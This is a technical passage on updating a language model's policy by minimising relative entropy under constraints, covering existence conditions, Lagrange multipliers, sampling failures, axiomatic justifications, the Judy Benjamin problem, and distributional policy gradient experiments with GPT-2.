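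A requirement can be convex even if it sets a proportion within a group whose size varies. "Log 80% of deletions", for example, is equivalent to requiring an average of zero for a feature that equals 0.2 for logged deletions, −0.8 for unlogged ones and 0 otherwise. A requirement that fixes the variance is not convex, because if two policies write replies with the same variance in length but different average lengths, a mixture of the two has a larger variance.

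Existence depends on whether the constraint set is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of policies in it. The constraint "Ask *more than* half the time" defines a set that is not closed. A policy that asks 51% of the time is closer to the base policy than one that asks 52%, and one that asks 50.1% is closer still. The relative entropy approaches 0.511 nats without reaching it, so no policy is closest. If "more than" is changed to "at least", a closest policy exists.

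Csiszar's theorem covers any convex constraint set that contains a policy with finite relative entropy to the base policy and is closed under variation distance, the sum of |q(x) − q′(x)| over all outputs. For such a set, the update exists. His proof takes a sequence of policies q₁, q₂, … in the set whose relative entropies approach the lowest possible value, and uses an analogue of the parallelogram identity from ordinary geometry. If r is the equal mixture of q_m and q_n, then

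KL(q_m‖p) + KL(q_n‖p) = 2 KL(r‖p) + KL(q_m‖r) + KL(q_n‖r).

The set of policies that meet the constraints is convex, so it also contains r, and KL(r‖p) cannot be below the lowest value. As m and n grow, the left side approaches twice that value, so the last two terms must approach zero. The policies in the sequence therefore get closer to one another and converge to a limit. The limit meets the constraints because the set is closed, and a further argument shows that its relative entropy is no higher than the lowest value.

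A closest distribution can exist even when the set is not convex. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states that one exists in any set that is closed in the weak topology. This is a stricter kind of closure because more sequences converge in the weak topology. The two kinds of closure coincide when there are finitely many outputs, which is why the operator who disliked unpredictability had two closest policies rather than none.

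Constraints on the averages of bounded features always give a closed set. If a feature stays between −B and B, its averages under two policies differ by at most B times the variation distance between them, so when a sequence of policies converges, the feature's average converges to its average under the limit policy. A language model with a maximum reply length has finitely many outputs, so all its features are bounded. For such a model, constraints that set an average to an exact value or require it to be at least some value give a unique update as long as some policy meets them all using only outputs that the base policy can produce.

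### Finite multipliers

As with pointwise constraints, the update may exist without finite multipliers. With several features, Smith and colleagues' condition for finite multipliers is that the required averages lie in the relative interior of the attainable set. For the triangle of asking and deletion rates, this means inside the triangle, not on its sides.

Operators can accidentally put the policy on a side, where some action has zero probability. Suppose one team wants the agent to ask for confirmation in 50% of cases and another wants it to complete the deletion in the other 50%. Together, these two distributional constraints reduce the probability of refusal from 0.10 under the base policy to zero, which amounts to a pointwise ban on refusing. The table shows the multipliers as the required deletion rate approaches 50%.

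| Required rate of deletion, with asking at 0.50 | Multiplier for asking | Multiplier for deletion | Refuses | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 3.91 | 1.81 | 0.01 | 0.541 |
| 0.499 | 6.21 | 4.13 | 0.001 | 0.565 |
| 0.4999 | 8.52 | 6.44 | 0.0001 | 0.569 |
| 0.50 | infinite | infinite | 0 | 0.570 |

Each tenfold cut in refusals adds about 2.3 to both multipliers, because the share of refusals can approach zero only if the factors on the other acts keep growing. But the relative entropy and the policy converge to finite limits. An operator who watches only the relative entropy would see nothing unusual in the last row, although the agent can no longer refuse even a dangerous request.

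Khalifa and colleagues deal with the boundary by capping the multipliers. They cite a theorem that finite multipliers can approximate the exact update as closely as desired, and they report that a cap gives a good approximation. The remaining error may matter for a prohibition. If the operator forbids silent deletion but caps the multiplier for that constraint at −10, the agent still deletes silently about once in 22,000 replies.

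Redundant features cause a milder problem. Suppose one constraint requires the agent to ask half the time, and a second requires it to refrain from asking half the time. All the attainable pairs of averages lie on a line segment, and the relative interior is the segment without its ends. The updated policy is unique, but the multipliers are not, since any pair whose difference is ln 9 gives the same probabilities. Redundancy can also make constraints infeasible. For example, if two classifiers detect rudeness in exactly the same texts, no policy can give them averages of 0.01 and 0.02.

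### Features without a maximum

So far every feature has had a highest value. When a feature has no highest value, the update can fail to exist even if the constraint is feasible and looks harmless.

Suppose the operator counts how many checks the agent makes before it deletes anything. Under the base policy, it makes n checks with probability

p(n) = 1/(1.202 n³), for n = 1, 2, 3, …,

where 1.202 is the sum of 1/n³ over all n. The average is about 1.37 checks, and the operator wants an average of 2. Exponential tilting would multiply p(n) by e^(λn). For any positive λ, this factor eventually grows faster than n³, so the weights add up to infinity and no rescaling can make them a distribution. When λ is zero or negative, the average stays at or below 1.37. No exponential tilt of the base policy makes 2 checks on average.

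Other policies do, and they can be extremely close to the base policy. Choose a large number n and let the agent follow the base policy with probability 1 − ε, but make exactly n checks with probability ε. The average is 2 if

ε = (2 − 1.37)/(n − 1.37),

which is about 0.63/n. Since relative entropy is convex, the mixture has a relative entropy of at most ε times that of a policy that always makes n checks:

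KL(q‖p) ≤ ε log(1/p(n)) ≈ (0.63/n) × (3 log n + 0.18).

The bound goes to zero as n grows, because log n grows far more slowly than n. It is 0.013 nats for n = 1,000 and 0.00003 nats for n = 1,000,000. The operator can therefore meet the constraint at a relative entropy as near zero as desired. Only the base policy has a relative entropy of exactly zero, and its 1.37 checks do not meet the constraint, so no policy attains the minimum.

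The failure occurs because p has a heavy tail, so the probability of a large n falls more slowly than any exponential. With p(n) = 2⁻ⁿ, a rare output with n checks would add about n log 2 to the bound instead of 3 log n, and this growth cancels the reduction from a smaller ε. The base average is then 2, and a multiplier of ln(4/3) raises it to 3 with a relative entropy of 0.17 nats. Csiszar proves more generally that if the average of exp(t|φ|) under q is finite for small t, then as a policy's relative entropy to q approaches zero, its average of φ must approach the average under q, and rare extreme outputs cannot prevent this.

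His existence theorem for unbounded features has two conditions. The required averages must lie in the interior of those attainable at finite relative entropy, and the multipliers for which Z is finite must form an open set, one that does not include its boundary. This set is open for 2⁻ⁿ, where it contains every multiplier below ln 2, but not for 1/n³, where it contains every multiplier up to and including zero. *Entropic Projections and Dominating Points* (2007) describes Csiszar's weaker notion, the generalised projection, which exists for any convex constraint set that contains a distribution with finite relative entropy. It is the limit of policies that meet the constraint and whose relative entropy approaches the minimum. In the checking example, this limit is the base policy, which does not meet the constraint.

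This problem arises only when the operator raises the average. Lowering it to 1.2 checks would work with an ordinary negative multiplier. Capping replies at 1,000 checks would also make the update exist again, but the policy would barely change, by at most about 0.013 nats, and it would reach its average of 2 mostly through rare replies with close to 1,000 checks. An operator who wants the typical reply to involve more checking should constrain something else, such as the proportion of replies with at least two checks. Similarly, heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward allow a large gain in average reward with little divergence from the original policy.

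### Estimating the multipliers from samples

Estimating Z from samples of the base policy in effect replaces that policy with one that gives equal probability to each sampled output and none to any other. Smith and colleagues explain that unique multipliers then exist only if the target lies in the interior of the convex hull of the sampled feature values, which can be much smaller than the hull under the original policy.

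In the file example, the sample must contain at least one reply that asks and one that does not. If the operator draws 20 replies, there is a 12% chance that none asks. The estimate of g is then 0.5λ, which increases without bound, even though the exact problem has the solution λ = ln 9. A sample that avoids this failure can still give a poor multiplier. If 6 replies in a sample of 100 ask, the estimated factor is 15.7 instead of 9, and applying it to the true base policy makes the agent ask 64% of the time. If 14 ask, the factor is 6.1 and the agent asks 41% of the time.

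The problem gets worse as constraints are added. In a simulation, Smith and colleagues gave each output k independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time, and required each to be present 80% of the time. The exact problem is feasible for any k, with a multiplier of ln 4 for each feature. But with 100,000 samples, the sampled problem was infeasible with high probability for k above 30.

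Counting the features in each sample shows why this must happen eventually. With 100 features, the target requires an average of 80 per output, which reweighting can reach only if at least one sample has 80 or more. The base policy produces such an output with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so all 100,000 samples will almost certainly fall short. The failure begins with far fewer features because the hull must surround the target in every direction, not only in the direction of the total.

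The same difficulty arose with real models. Smith and colleagues wanted two protein-design models, Genie2 and ESM3-open, to match natural proteins in how much of each structure is alpha helix and beta strand. They set 99 constraints, each fixing the proportion of proteins whose helix and strand fractions fall below a given pair of cutoffs. With 2,500 samples, they had to reduce the 99 constraints to 15 to make the sampled problem feasible. The base models produce few proteins with many beta strands, so the samples probably left parts of the natural range empty. A second method, CGM-relax, does not estimate multipliers beforehand and could use all 99 constraints.

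### Policies that a network can represent

The conditions above concern all possible policies, but a network with a fixed architecture can represent only some of them. The set it can represent is generally not convex. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies, and a mixture of two policies in the set may lie outside it.

Suppose a small network decides independently whether to ask and whether to log the deletion, each with a probability of one half. The operator wants every reply to do exactly one of the two. Among all policies, the unique update asks without logging half the time and logs without asking the other half, with a relative entropy of 0.69 nats. The network cannot represent this policy, because each choice depends on the other. With independent choices, only two policies meet the constraint: one always asks and never logs, and the other always logs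 and never asks. Both have a relative entropy of 1.39 nats, so they are equally close, and mixing them equally gives the unique update. If each probability comes from a softmax, it can never be exactly 0 or 1, so no policy the network can represent meets the constraint.

A language model that generates one token at a time can make its second choice depend on its first, so it could represent this target. Smith and colleagues expect the best policy in an expressive family to be close to the target distribution. This is plausible for large networks, but their theorem guarantees existence and uniqueness only for the target. Two training runs with the same base policy and constraints may therefore produce different policies.

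### Prompts of zero probability

The update also may not be unique in situations that the operator's calculation gives no weight. Smith and colleagues' theorem establishes uniqueness except on events with zero probability under the base distribution. When a constraint averages over a list of prompts, these events include every prompt missing from the list. Behaviour on those prompts affects neither the constraint nor the average relative entropy.

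In the earlier example of requests to delete photographs and tax records, the update multiplied the odds of asking by 14.9. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete e-mails, and that under the base policy the agent asks first in 5% of such cases. The rate stays at 5% if the operator leaves unlisted prompts alone, but rises to 44% if the operator applies the same multiplier everywhere. Both policies minimise the average relative entropy over the list. Adding e-mail requests to the list, even with a small weight, makes the update for them unique.

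A similar gap appears within a reply. After an update that forbids silent deletion, no output begins with an unannounced delete command, so V is zero for any text that begins this way. If another program inserts such a command into the agent's record and has the agent continue, the rule for the next token divides zero by zero, so the update does not specify what the agent should do next.

### Tolerances, penalties and a broader base

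If an operator's problem has no solution, the simplest way to relax it is to replace exact averages with ranges. *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models* (2021) relates such inequality constraints to Csiszar's general framework, where the averages need only lie in a convex set. A range often makes a sampled problem feasible too, but the updated average will usually be at the end of the range nearest the base policy. If the operator in the file example accepts any asking rate from 45% to 55%, the agent will ask 45% of the time.

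The smallest tolerance that makes the constraints feasible is rarely a good choice. If the operator who wanted at least 50% asking and 60% deletion lowers both figures by 5 points, the only feasible proportions are 45% asking and 55% deletion, with no refusals. Lowering both by 10 points gives a policy that asks 40% of the time, deletes 53% and refuses the remaining 7%. The software's stopping rule can also introduce a tolerance. Khalifa and colleagues stop adjusting their multipliers once the squared distance between the estimated and required averages is below 0.01. With a single constraint, they could stop at an asking rate of 41% when 50% was required.

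A penalty drops the requirement and charges for missing it. For a weight w, the operator minimises

(distance between actual and required averages)² + w × KL(q‖p).

Smith and colleagues prove that this problem has a unique solution, which is an exponential tilt, even if the target is unattainable or the features are redundant. However, the solution generally misses the target. In the file example, the agent asks 41% of the time with w = 0.1 and 49% with w = 0.01. If an exact update exists, the miss is at most the square root of w times that update's relative entropy. The miss is more serious for prohibitions. With the same two weights, an agent that should never delete silently still does so 11% and 2% of the time. If the constraints are inconsistent, a very small w leads to the nearest attainable averages, so the operator who asked for exactly 50% and 60% would again get an agent that almost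 never refuses. The proof also assumes that the multipliers with finite Z form an open set. A penalty therefore does not help with the heavy-tailed checking example, where both terms can come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it.

When the base policy hardly ever shows the wanted behaviour, the operator can broaden it first, for example by mixing in a second policy, perhaps the same model with an instruction to ask before deleting. If the original policy asks with probability 10⁻¹² and the operator replaces 1% of it with a policy that always asks, 100 samples from the mixture will contain about one request. Raising the rate to 50% then requires a move of only 1.6 nats from the mixture. The result is still at least 13.1 nats from the original policy, and the wording of the requests comes almost entirely from the second policy.

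Another way to broaden a base policy is to sample from it with more randomness. Smith and colleagues tried this with the protein models as an alternative to calibration. The designs became more varied, but 74% of Genie2's failed a test of physical plausibility, compared with 14% after calibration. ESM3-open's failure rate at the higher sampling temperature was 97%.

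## Why relative entropy is used to measure the change

If we measured closeness with something other than relative entropy, the same base policy and constraints would often give a different update. The best-known defence of relative entropy is Shore and Johnson's set of four axioms, published in 1980, which state requirements that any sensible method of updating should meet. Shore and Johnson started from these requirements rather than from a definition of information. They proved that, among methods that minimise some function of q and p, only those that minimise relative entropy, or a function that always gives the same answer, meet all four.

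### Shore and Johnson's axioms

The uniqueness axiom requires that a given base policy and set of constraints always yield a single answer. This rules out variation distance, because several policies can tie for the smallest distance. If the agent in the file example must ask first with probability 0.50, asking gains 0.40 and the other acts together lose 0.40, so the distance is 0.80 as long as none of the other acts gains probability. The tilted policy has this distance, but so do the policy that takes the whole 0.40 from silent deletion and the policy that never logs a deletion or refuses.

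Under the invariance axiom, the answer must not depend on how the operator describes the outputs. If an agent chooses how long to wait before retrying a command, an engineer who records the wait in seconds and one who records its logarithm should end up with the same behaviour. Similarly, for a finite list of outputs, the answer should not depend on how finely the list divides them. Minimising the sum of squared differences, (q(x) − p(x))², fails this requirement. In the file example, it gives 0.15 to logged deletion, 0.35 to silent deletion and nothing to refusal. If two equally common commands for silent deletion are listed separately in the agent's log, the same calculation gives 0.20 to logged deletion and 0.30 in total to silent deletion, though neither the agent nor the constraint has changed.

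Subset independence applies when the operator fixes the total probability of each of several groups of outputs. It requires that updating the proportions within one group on its own give the same result as updating everything together. Squared differences also fail this requirement. Setting the probability of asking to 0.50 fixes the total for the other three acts, but the operator has not constrained the proportions among them. Updating that group separately would therefore keep the ratio of 3:5:1, whereas the joint update eliminates refusals.

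System independence requires that updating unrelated systems separately or together give the same result. Suppose an agent handles one file request and one e-mail request independently, asks first in 10% of cases of each kind, and must now ask in 50% of each. If the operator updates the two separately, the agent asks about both requests 25% of the time, about exactly one 50% of the time and about neither 25% of the time. Minimising KL(q‖p) over pairs of replies gives the same proportions. Minimising the chi-squared divergence, Σ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x), over pairs gives 9%, 82% and 9%. This makes the two decisions to ask depend on each other, which neither the original policy nor the new constraints require.

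In outline, the proof uses subset independence to show that the measure must be a sum with one term for each output, and invariance to show that each term must be q(x) times a function of q(x)/p(x). The chi-squared divergence also has this form, but system independence rules out every function except the logarithm, which turns the product of two ratios into a sum. Other sets of requirements lead to the same rule. Paris (1998) argues in *Common sense and maximum entropy* that a single common-sense principle is enough in a rather narrow setting.

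### Objections to the axioms

In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, Uffink (1997) argues that the uniqueness proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He shows that a wider class of rules, based on Rényi entropies, also meets the reasonable part of the requirements.

The file and e-mail requests show how system independence can be too strong. Knowing an average for each of two systems does not tell us that the systems are independent, but the axiom makes the updated distribution treat them as if they were. A weaker axiom would apply only when we already know that they remain independent. Every Rényi divergence,

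D_α(q‖p) = log( Σ q(x)^α p(x)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1), for positive α other than 1,

passes this weaker test, because its value for a pair of independent systems is the sum of its values for each. Relative entropy is the limit as α approaches 1, while α = 2 gives the same updates as the chi-squared divergence.

More recent work in physics has extended the objection. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) also finds that the axioms admit a one-parameter family of entropies, and illustrates this with a two-qubit quantum system and the momenta of particles from proton collisions. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) recommends this family for strongly correlated systems, which often violate system independence. Defenders of relative entropy reply that the parameter α must have the same value for all systems, because we can treat any two systems as one. They then apply the law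 of large numbers to many identical systems to fix that value at 1.

The strong axiom is easier to defend for a policy than for a belief. A physicist who does not know how two systems interact has no grounds for ruling out a correlation between them, but an operator who asks for two changes and wants everything else left alone has good reason not to introduce one. Minimising KL(q‖p) also does not erase a correlation that the base policy already has. If the odds that the agent asks about e-mail are three times as high when it asks about files as when it does not, separate constraints on the two rates leave that factor of three unchanged.

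Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a different objection in 1971, against Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy. Suppose a system has energy levels 1, 2 and 3, and we know nothing else about it. The principle gives each level a probability of 1/3. If we then learn the average energy, it gives the middle level a probability of 1/(1 + e^λ + e^−λ), which is 1/3 if the average is 2 and lower for any other average. But our present probability for the middle level should equal the average of the probabilities we expect to have after learning the energy. Since none of those probabilities exceeds 1/3, they can average 1/3 only if we are already certain that the average energy is 2, and knowing only the energy levels gives us no reason to be certain of that.

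Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that the result contains no inconsistency and demonstrates agreement with Bayes' equation. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, maintained the criticism, and Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, rejected a further defence by Hobson. Uffink, in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, argues that whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian conditioning depends crucially on the rule used to turn data into constraints.

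An operator can ignore this dispute. The objection depends on assigning a probability to each average that we might learn, but an operator chooses the average instead of learning it, so the base policy need not equal the average of all the policies that its operator might later impose.

### The Judy Benjamin problem

P. M. Williams (1980) also argued for minimizing relative entropy because it agrees with both ordinary conditioning and Jeffrey's rule, and so extends Bayesian updating to constraints that neither covers. However, minimizing the chi-squared divergence agrees with both rules too, so this agreement does not single out relative entropy. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) therefore tested relative entropy minimization on a different kind of constraint.

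Van Fraassen's example uses Judy Benjamin, a soldier from a film comedy who gets lost during war games. She gives a probability of 1/2 to being in her own Blue Army's territory and 1/4 to being in each of two Red Army areas, the headquarters area and the second company area. An officer tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the headquarters area. The minimum cross-entropy update raises her probability of being in Blue territory from 0.50 to 0.532, though the officer said he did not know which territory she was in. Van Fraassen remarked that she seemed to be indulging in wishful thinking.

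The same numbers can describe a policy. Suppose a model complies with a kind of request half the time, refuses with an explanation a quarter of the time, and refuses without one a quarter of the time. The operator asks only that three quarters of refusals include an explanation. We define a feature that equals 0.25 for explained refusals, −0.75 for unexplained ones and 0 for compliance, and require its average to be zero. The multiplier is ln 3, and the refusal rate falls from 0.50 to 0.467.

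| Constraint | Complies | Refuses and explains | Refuses without explaining | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Explains three quarters of refusals | 0.533 | 0.351 | 0.117 | 0.063 |
| The same, and refusal rate stays at 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.065 |
| Never refuses without explaining | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.288 |

To see why, let r be the new refusal rate. By the chain rule, the relative entropy has one part for the change in r and another for the change within refusals. Moving the explained share of refusals from 1/2 to 3/4 contributes 0.131 nats per refusal, so

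KL(q‖p) = r log(r/0.5) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/0.5) + 0.131 r.

The first two terms add up to zero at r = 0.5 and barely rise when r is slightly different. The last term is proportional to r, so it shrinks as refusals become rarer, because the altered proportions then apply to fewer outputs. The minimum is therefore a little below 0.5.

A sampling argument is more intuitive. Suppose we draw large batches of replies from the base policy and keep only those in which at least three quarters of the refusals include an explanation. A batch with few refusals is more likely to reach that share by chance, so the batches we keep contain fewer refusals than usual. As the batches grow, the proportions of each kind of reply in those we keep approach the minimum cross-entropy update.

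The refusal rate would also fall to 0.467 if the operator wanted only a quarter of refusals explained, so the direction of the change doesn't depend on whether explaining refusals is good. In the file example, requiring the agent to log 80% of its deletions would reduce deletions from 80% to 73% of replies. Fewer deletions may be welcome, but if the requests in the refusal example are dangerous, the model now complies with about three more in every hundred.

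In a note to van Fraassen, Williams defended the result by considering what happens as the share of refusals that must be explained approaches 100%. The compliance rate then approaches 2/3. At 100%, the constraint forbids unexplained refusals, and ordinary conditioning gives exactly 2/3. A rule that held compliance at 1/2 for every lower share would have to jump to 2/3 at 100% or contradict conditioning there. Van Fraassen accepted that this might be the start of the justification he had found missing.

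Others still saw a defect. In slides for a talk, Douven and Romeijn (2009) observed that each distance discussed for the problem changes Judy's probability of being in Red territory by a different amount, and that no principle tells us which distance to choose. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011) argues that Jeffrey's rule solves the problem after all and corresponds to minimising a particular distance. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, by contrast, defends the maximum entropy answer and argues that its opponents misapply independence assumptions.

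Philosophers disagree about what Judy's evidence supports, but an operator only has to decide what the model should do. If the refusal rate should stay at 0.50, the operator can add that as a second constraint. The constraints then fix the total for every kind of output, so Jeffrey's rule gives the answer, and the relative entropy rises by only 0.002 nats. Without the second constraint, subset independence could not have kept the refusal rate from falling, because Shore and Johnson's axiom applies only when the group totals are given. Williams's argument from continuity does not rule out adding this constraint, because the operator can fix the refusal rate even when forbidding all unexplained refusals.

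### Beliefs and behaviour

Shore and Johnson meant their axioms for inference, where two correct ways of using the same evidence should agree because they concern the same unknown facts. A policy is not a claim about the world, so an operator needs other reasons to accept the axioms.

Some of those reasons are good. Without invariance, an agent's behaviour would depend on how its log divides commands. Without subset independence, it could depend on whether two teams ran their updates separately or together. Uniqueness makes an update reproducible, although an operator might prefer to choose among several equally close policies on other grounds. Van Fraassen also defended the rule as a way to avoid jumping to unwarranted conclusions, but this has no direct counterpart for behaviour, because making a policy ask more often does not involve drawing a conclusion.

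The sampled batches give a reason for using relative entropy that does not involve beliefs. If the base policy in the file example generated many batches of 20 replies, about seven in a million would contain at least ten replies that ask first. The replies in those batches would still have the base policy's usual wording, and the other acts would, on average, keep their ratio of 3 : 5 : 1. The update imitates this selection, so it suits an operator who thinks the base policy is good in most respects and wants more of something it already does. The operator has less reason to preserve the base policy's requests for confirmation if they are poor, or its other acts if they are dangerous. Relative entropy does not measure consequences, so a policy that diverges only slightly from the base policy can still do serious harm.

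Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun applied relative entropy directly to acting agents in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2010). They consider a designer who has a suitable policy for each of several possible environments but does not know which environment the agent will meet. The designer wants a single agent that minimizes the expected relative entropy from the suitable policy to the agent's own. The suitable policy comes first in this divergence and the policy being chosen comes second, the reverse of the order in a policy update.

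If the agent treats its own past actions as ordinary observations, it can mistake its choices for evidence about its environment. Suppose half of users are careful and half are hurried, and the suitable policy asks careful users for confirmation 90% of the time and hurried users 10% of the time. The agent serves an unknown user and, by chance, does not ask. Counting this as an observation lowers its probability that the user is careful from 50% to 10%, so it asks next time with a probability of only 18%, even though the user has done nothing to reveal which kind they are. Ortega and Braun therefore treat past actions as interventions, a term from the theory of causation for events brought about from outside. The agent then learns only from what follows its actions, and in this example it still asks with a probability of 50%. An operator who only changes the probabilities of one reply does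 not need this distinction, which arises because the agent has to infer something about its environment.

### Other measures of change

Relative entropy belongs to a family called f-divergences, which engineers also use as training losses. Each has the form

D_f(q‖p) = Σ p(x) f( q(x)/p(x) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(t) = t log t gives KL(q‖p), −log t gives KL(p‖q), (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and (√t − 1)² gives the squared Hellinger distance, which is symmetric in p and q. When a constraint sets only the total probability of one group of outputs, all four give the same update, because each preserves the ratios inside and outside the group. Their results differ for the refusal example and for the pair of file and e-mail requests. The last two columns of the table show whether the measure stays finite when an update removes an output or introduces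 one that the base policy never produces.

| Measure | Refusal rate when three quarters need an explanation | Rate of asking about both requests | Can remove an output | Can introduce an output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p) | 0.467 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.500 | 0.41 | No | Yes |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.483 | 0.37 | Yes | Yes |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.444 | 0.09 | Yes | No |

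Reversing the arguments to KL(p‖q) keeps the refusal rate at 0.50, because the change within refusals is then weighted by the base policy's refusal rate, which stays the same even if the new policy refuses less often. But the reversal also links two unrelated requests that the agent used to handle independently. The agent now asks about both 41% of the time and about neither 41% of the time. Minimising KL(p‖q) also cannot remove an output, although pointwise constraints often require this. Abbas and colleagues show that when p is uniform, minimising KL(q‖p) gives the principle of maximum entropy, while minimising KL(p‖q) maximises the average of log q over all outputs, which penalises probabilities close to zero much more severely.

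Another option is for the operator to give more weight to the rates of behaviour that matter most. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* does something similar when it extends its distances to allow for how firmly entrenched different propositions are. In the refusal example, multiplying the refusal rate's part of the relative entropy by ten would leave that rate at 0.497. A constraint would hold it at exactly 0.50, but a weight allows a compromise when requirements conflict.

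Unlike these measures, transport distances take account of how much one output resembles another. The operator assigns a distance to each pair of outputs, and the distance between two policies is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved. This total stays finite even if the base policy never produces the wanted output. It also does not depend on how rare an output was to begin with, so moving one percentage point of probability to an output over a given distance counts the same whether the output's old probability was one in a trillion or one half.

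The result depends entirely on the distances. Suppose the operator in the file example judges refusal to be one unit from asking, because both leave the files intact, with logged deletion at two units and silent deletion at three. The smallest change by this measure that makes the agent ask half the time takes all 0.10 from refusal and all 0.30 from logged deletion. The agent still silently deletes the files in the other half of cases, because silent deletion is the act least like asking. If the operator reverses the distances, the whole 0.40 comes from silent deletion, but the operator is then using the distances to express a preference for fewer silent deletions instead of to describe resemblance. A constraint on silent deletion would state that preference more directly.

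## Training a neural network to match the updated distribution

Minimizing relative entropy subject to the operator's constraints gives the exact target distribution, q, but generating text directly from q takes far too much computation. Engineers therefore adjust the network's weights to bring its policy, π, close to q.

### Estimating the multipliers

In 2020 Khalifa and colleagues divided this work into two stages. They first estimate the multipliers, which fixes the target:

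1. Draw many outputs from the base policy p. For distributional constraints they drew 20,000.
2. Give each output x the weight exp(λ·φ(x)), leaving λ undetermined for now.
3. Estimate the average of each feature under the tilted policy as Σ exp(λ·φ(x)) φ(x) / Σ exp(λ·φ(x)), where both sums run over the sampled outputs.
4. Adjust λ by gradient descent until the estimated averages are close to the required ones.

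This method is importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to estimate an average under another. This version is self-normalised because it divides by the sum of the weights, so the engineer doesn't need to know Z. In the file example, if 10 of 100 sampled replies ask first, the estimated rate of asking is 10e^λ/(10e^λ + 90). Setting this to 0.50 gives e^λ = 9, as before. The engineer draws the samples only once and reuses them for every value of λ.

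Khalifa and colleagues minimise the squared distance between the two sets of averages. Smith and colleagues instead maximise the sampled version of the dual function g. Both methods have the same solution if the sampled constraints are feasible.

### Distributional policy gradient

The second stage trains the network to minimise the cross-entropy H(q, π), which is the average of −log π under the target q. Because q is now fixed, this also minimises KL(q‖π).

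If the engineer had samples from q, this would be ordinary supervised training. For each example x, the computer would calculate ∇ log π(x), the change to the network's weights that raises the probability of x fastest, and take a small step in that direction. Without such samples, it can draw from another distribution r, the proposal, and correct for the difference by weighting each sample by q(x)/r(x). The direction in which to move the weights is then

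average under r of [ q(x)/r(x) ] ∇ log π(x).

This is distributional policy gradient, or DPG, which Parshakova and colleagues had introduced in 2019. Khalifa and colleagues added a rule for improving the proposal, and called the result KL-adaptive DPG:

1. Set both the network and the proposal to the base policy.
2. Draw an output x from the proposal and compute p(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) / r(x), which equals q(x)/r(x) apart from the constant factor Z. If all the constraints are pointwise, use p(x)/r(x) for an output that complies and 0 for any other.
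3. Move the network's weights a small step along ∇ log π(x), multiplied by this number.
4. After many such steps, estimate KL(q‖π) and KL(q‖r) from the same samples. If the network is closer to the target than the proposal is, make the current network the new proposal.
5. Return to step 2.

The comparison in step 4 requires Z, which the algorithm estimates as a running average of the numbers from step 2. This estimate improves during training because samples accumulate and the proposal moves closer to the target.

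Changing the proposal matters because uneven weights waste samples. In the file example, q/p is 5 for a reply that asks and 0.56 for any other, so 100 replies from the base policy have an effective sample size of about 36, meaning they are about as useful as 36 replies from the target. Once the network asks 40% of the time and is used as the proposal, the weights are 1.25 and 0.83, and the effective sample size rises to 96. The gain is much larger for rare behaviour. If the base policy asked only once in 1,000 replies, 100,000 replies from it would have an effective sample size of about 400.

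Khalifa and colleagues tested the rule by requiring every text to contain "US", "Paris" or "Vampire". These words appeared in roughly one in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of GPT-2's texts, respectively. Training converged much faster with a changing proposal than with a fixed one, and the advantage was larger for rarer words. Using variation distance instead of relative entropy in step 4 made little difference.

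### Results with GPT-2

The main tests used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Seventeen experiments each imposed a single pointwise constraint: nine required a particular word, four required at least one word from a list on some topic, and four required text that a classifier would give a certain label, such as "very positive".

They compared DPG with three forms of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise a numerical reward. Rewarding compliance alone raised the rate of compliance fastest, but moved the network far from GPT-2 and produced phrases like "High quality performance high quality performance product". A second baseline, which used the target's own unnormalised probability as the reward, did worse on variety. With the "very positive" classifier, all 10,000 texts sampled from it were the same sentence. A network that maximises its average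 reward does best by always producing the highest-reward output, whereas a network that matches a distribution has to produce each output with the probability the target gives it.

The third baseline rewarded compliance and subtracted a penalty for divergence from GPT-2. It complied slightly more often than DPG, averaged over the 17 experiments, but its training was less stable and its texts were less varied. In the same classifier experiment, one sentence made up 4,418 of its 10,000 samples. The DPG networks stayed closest to both GPT-2 and the target, but did not always comply. Their average compliance was still rising when training stopped, after 30,000 steps according to the main text or 3,000 according to the appendix.

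For distributional constraints, Khalifa and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. The resulting base policy wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. They used a rule based on pronouns to identify biographies of women, and word lists to identify professions.

| Experiment | Feature | Required | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
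| Four professions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Women in sports | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Women in art | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Women in business | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| | Business | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
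| Women in science | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The text has slightly different values for women in the first experiment (35.6%) and science in the second (20.3%).

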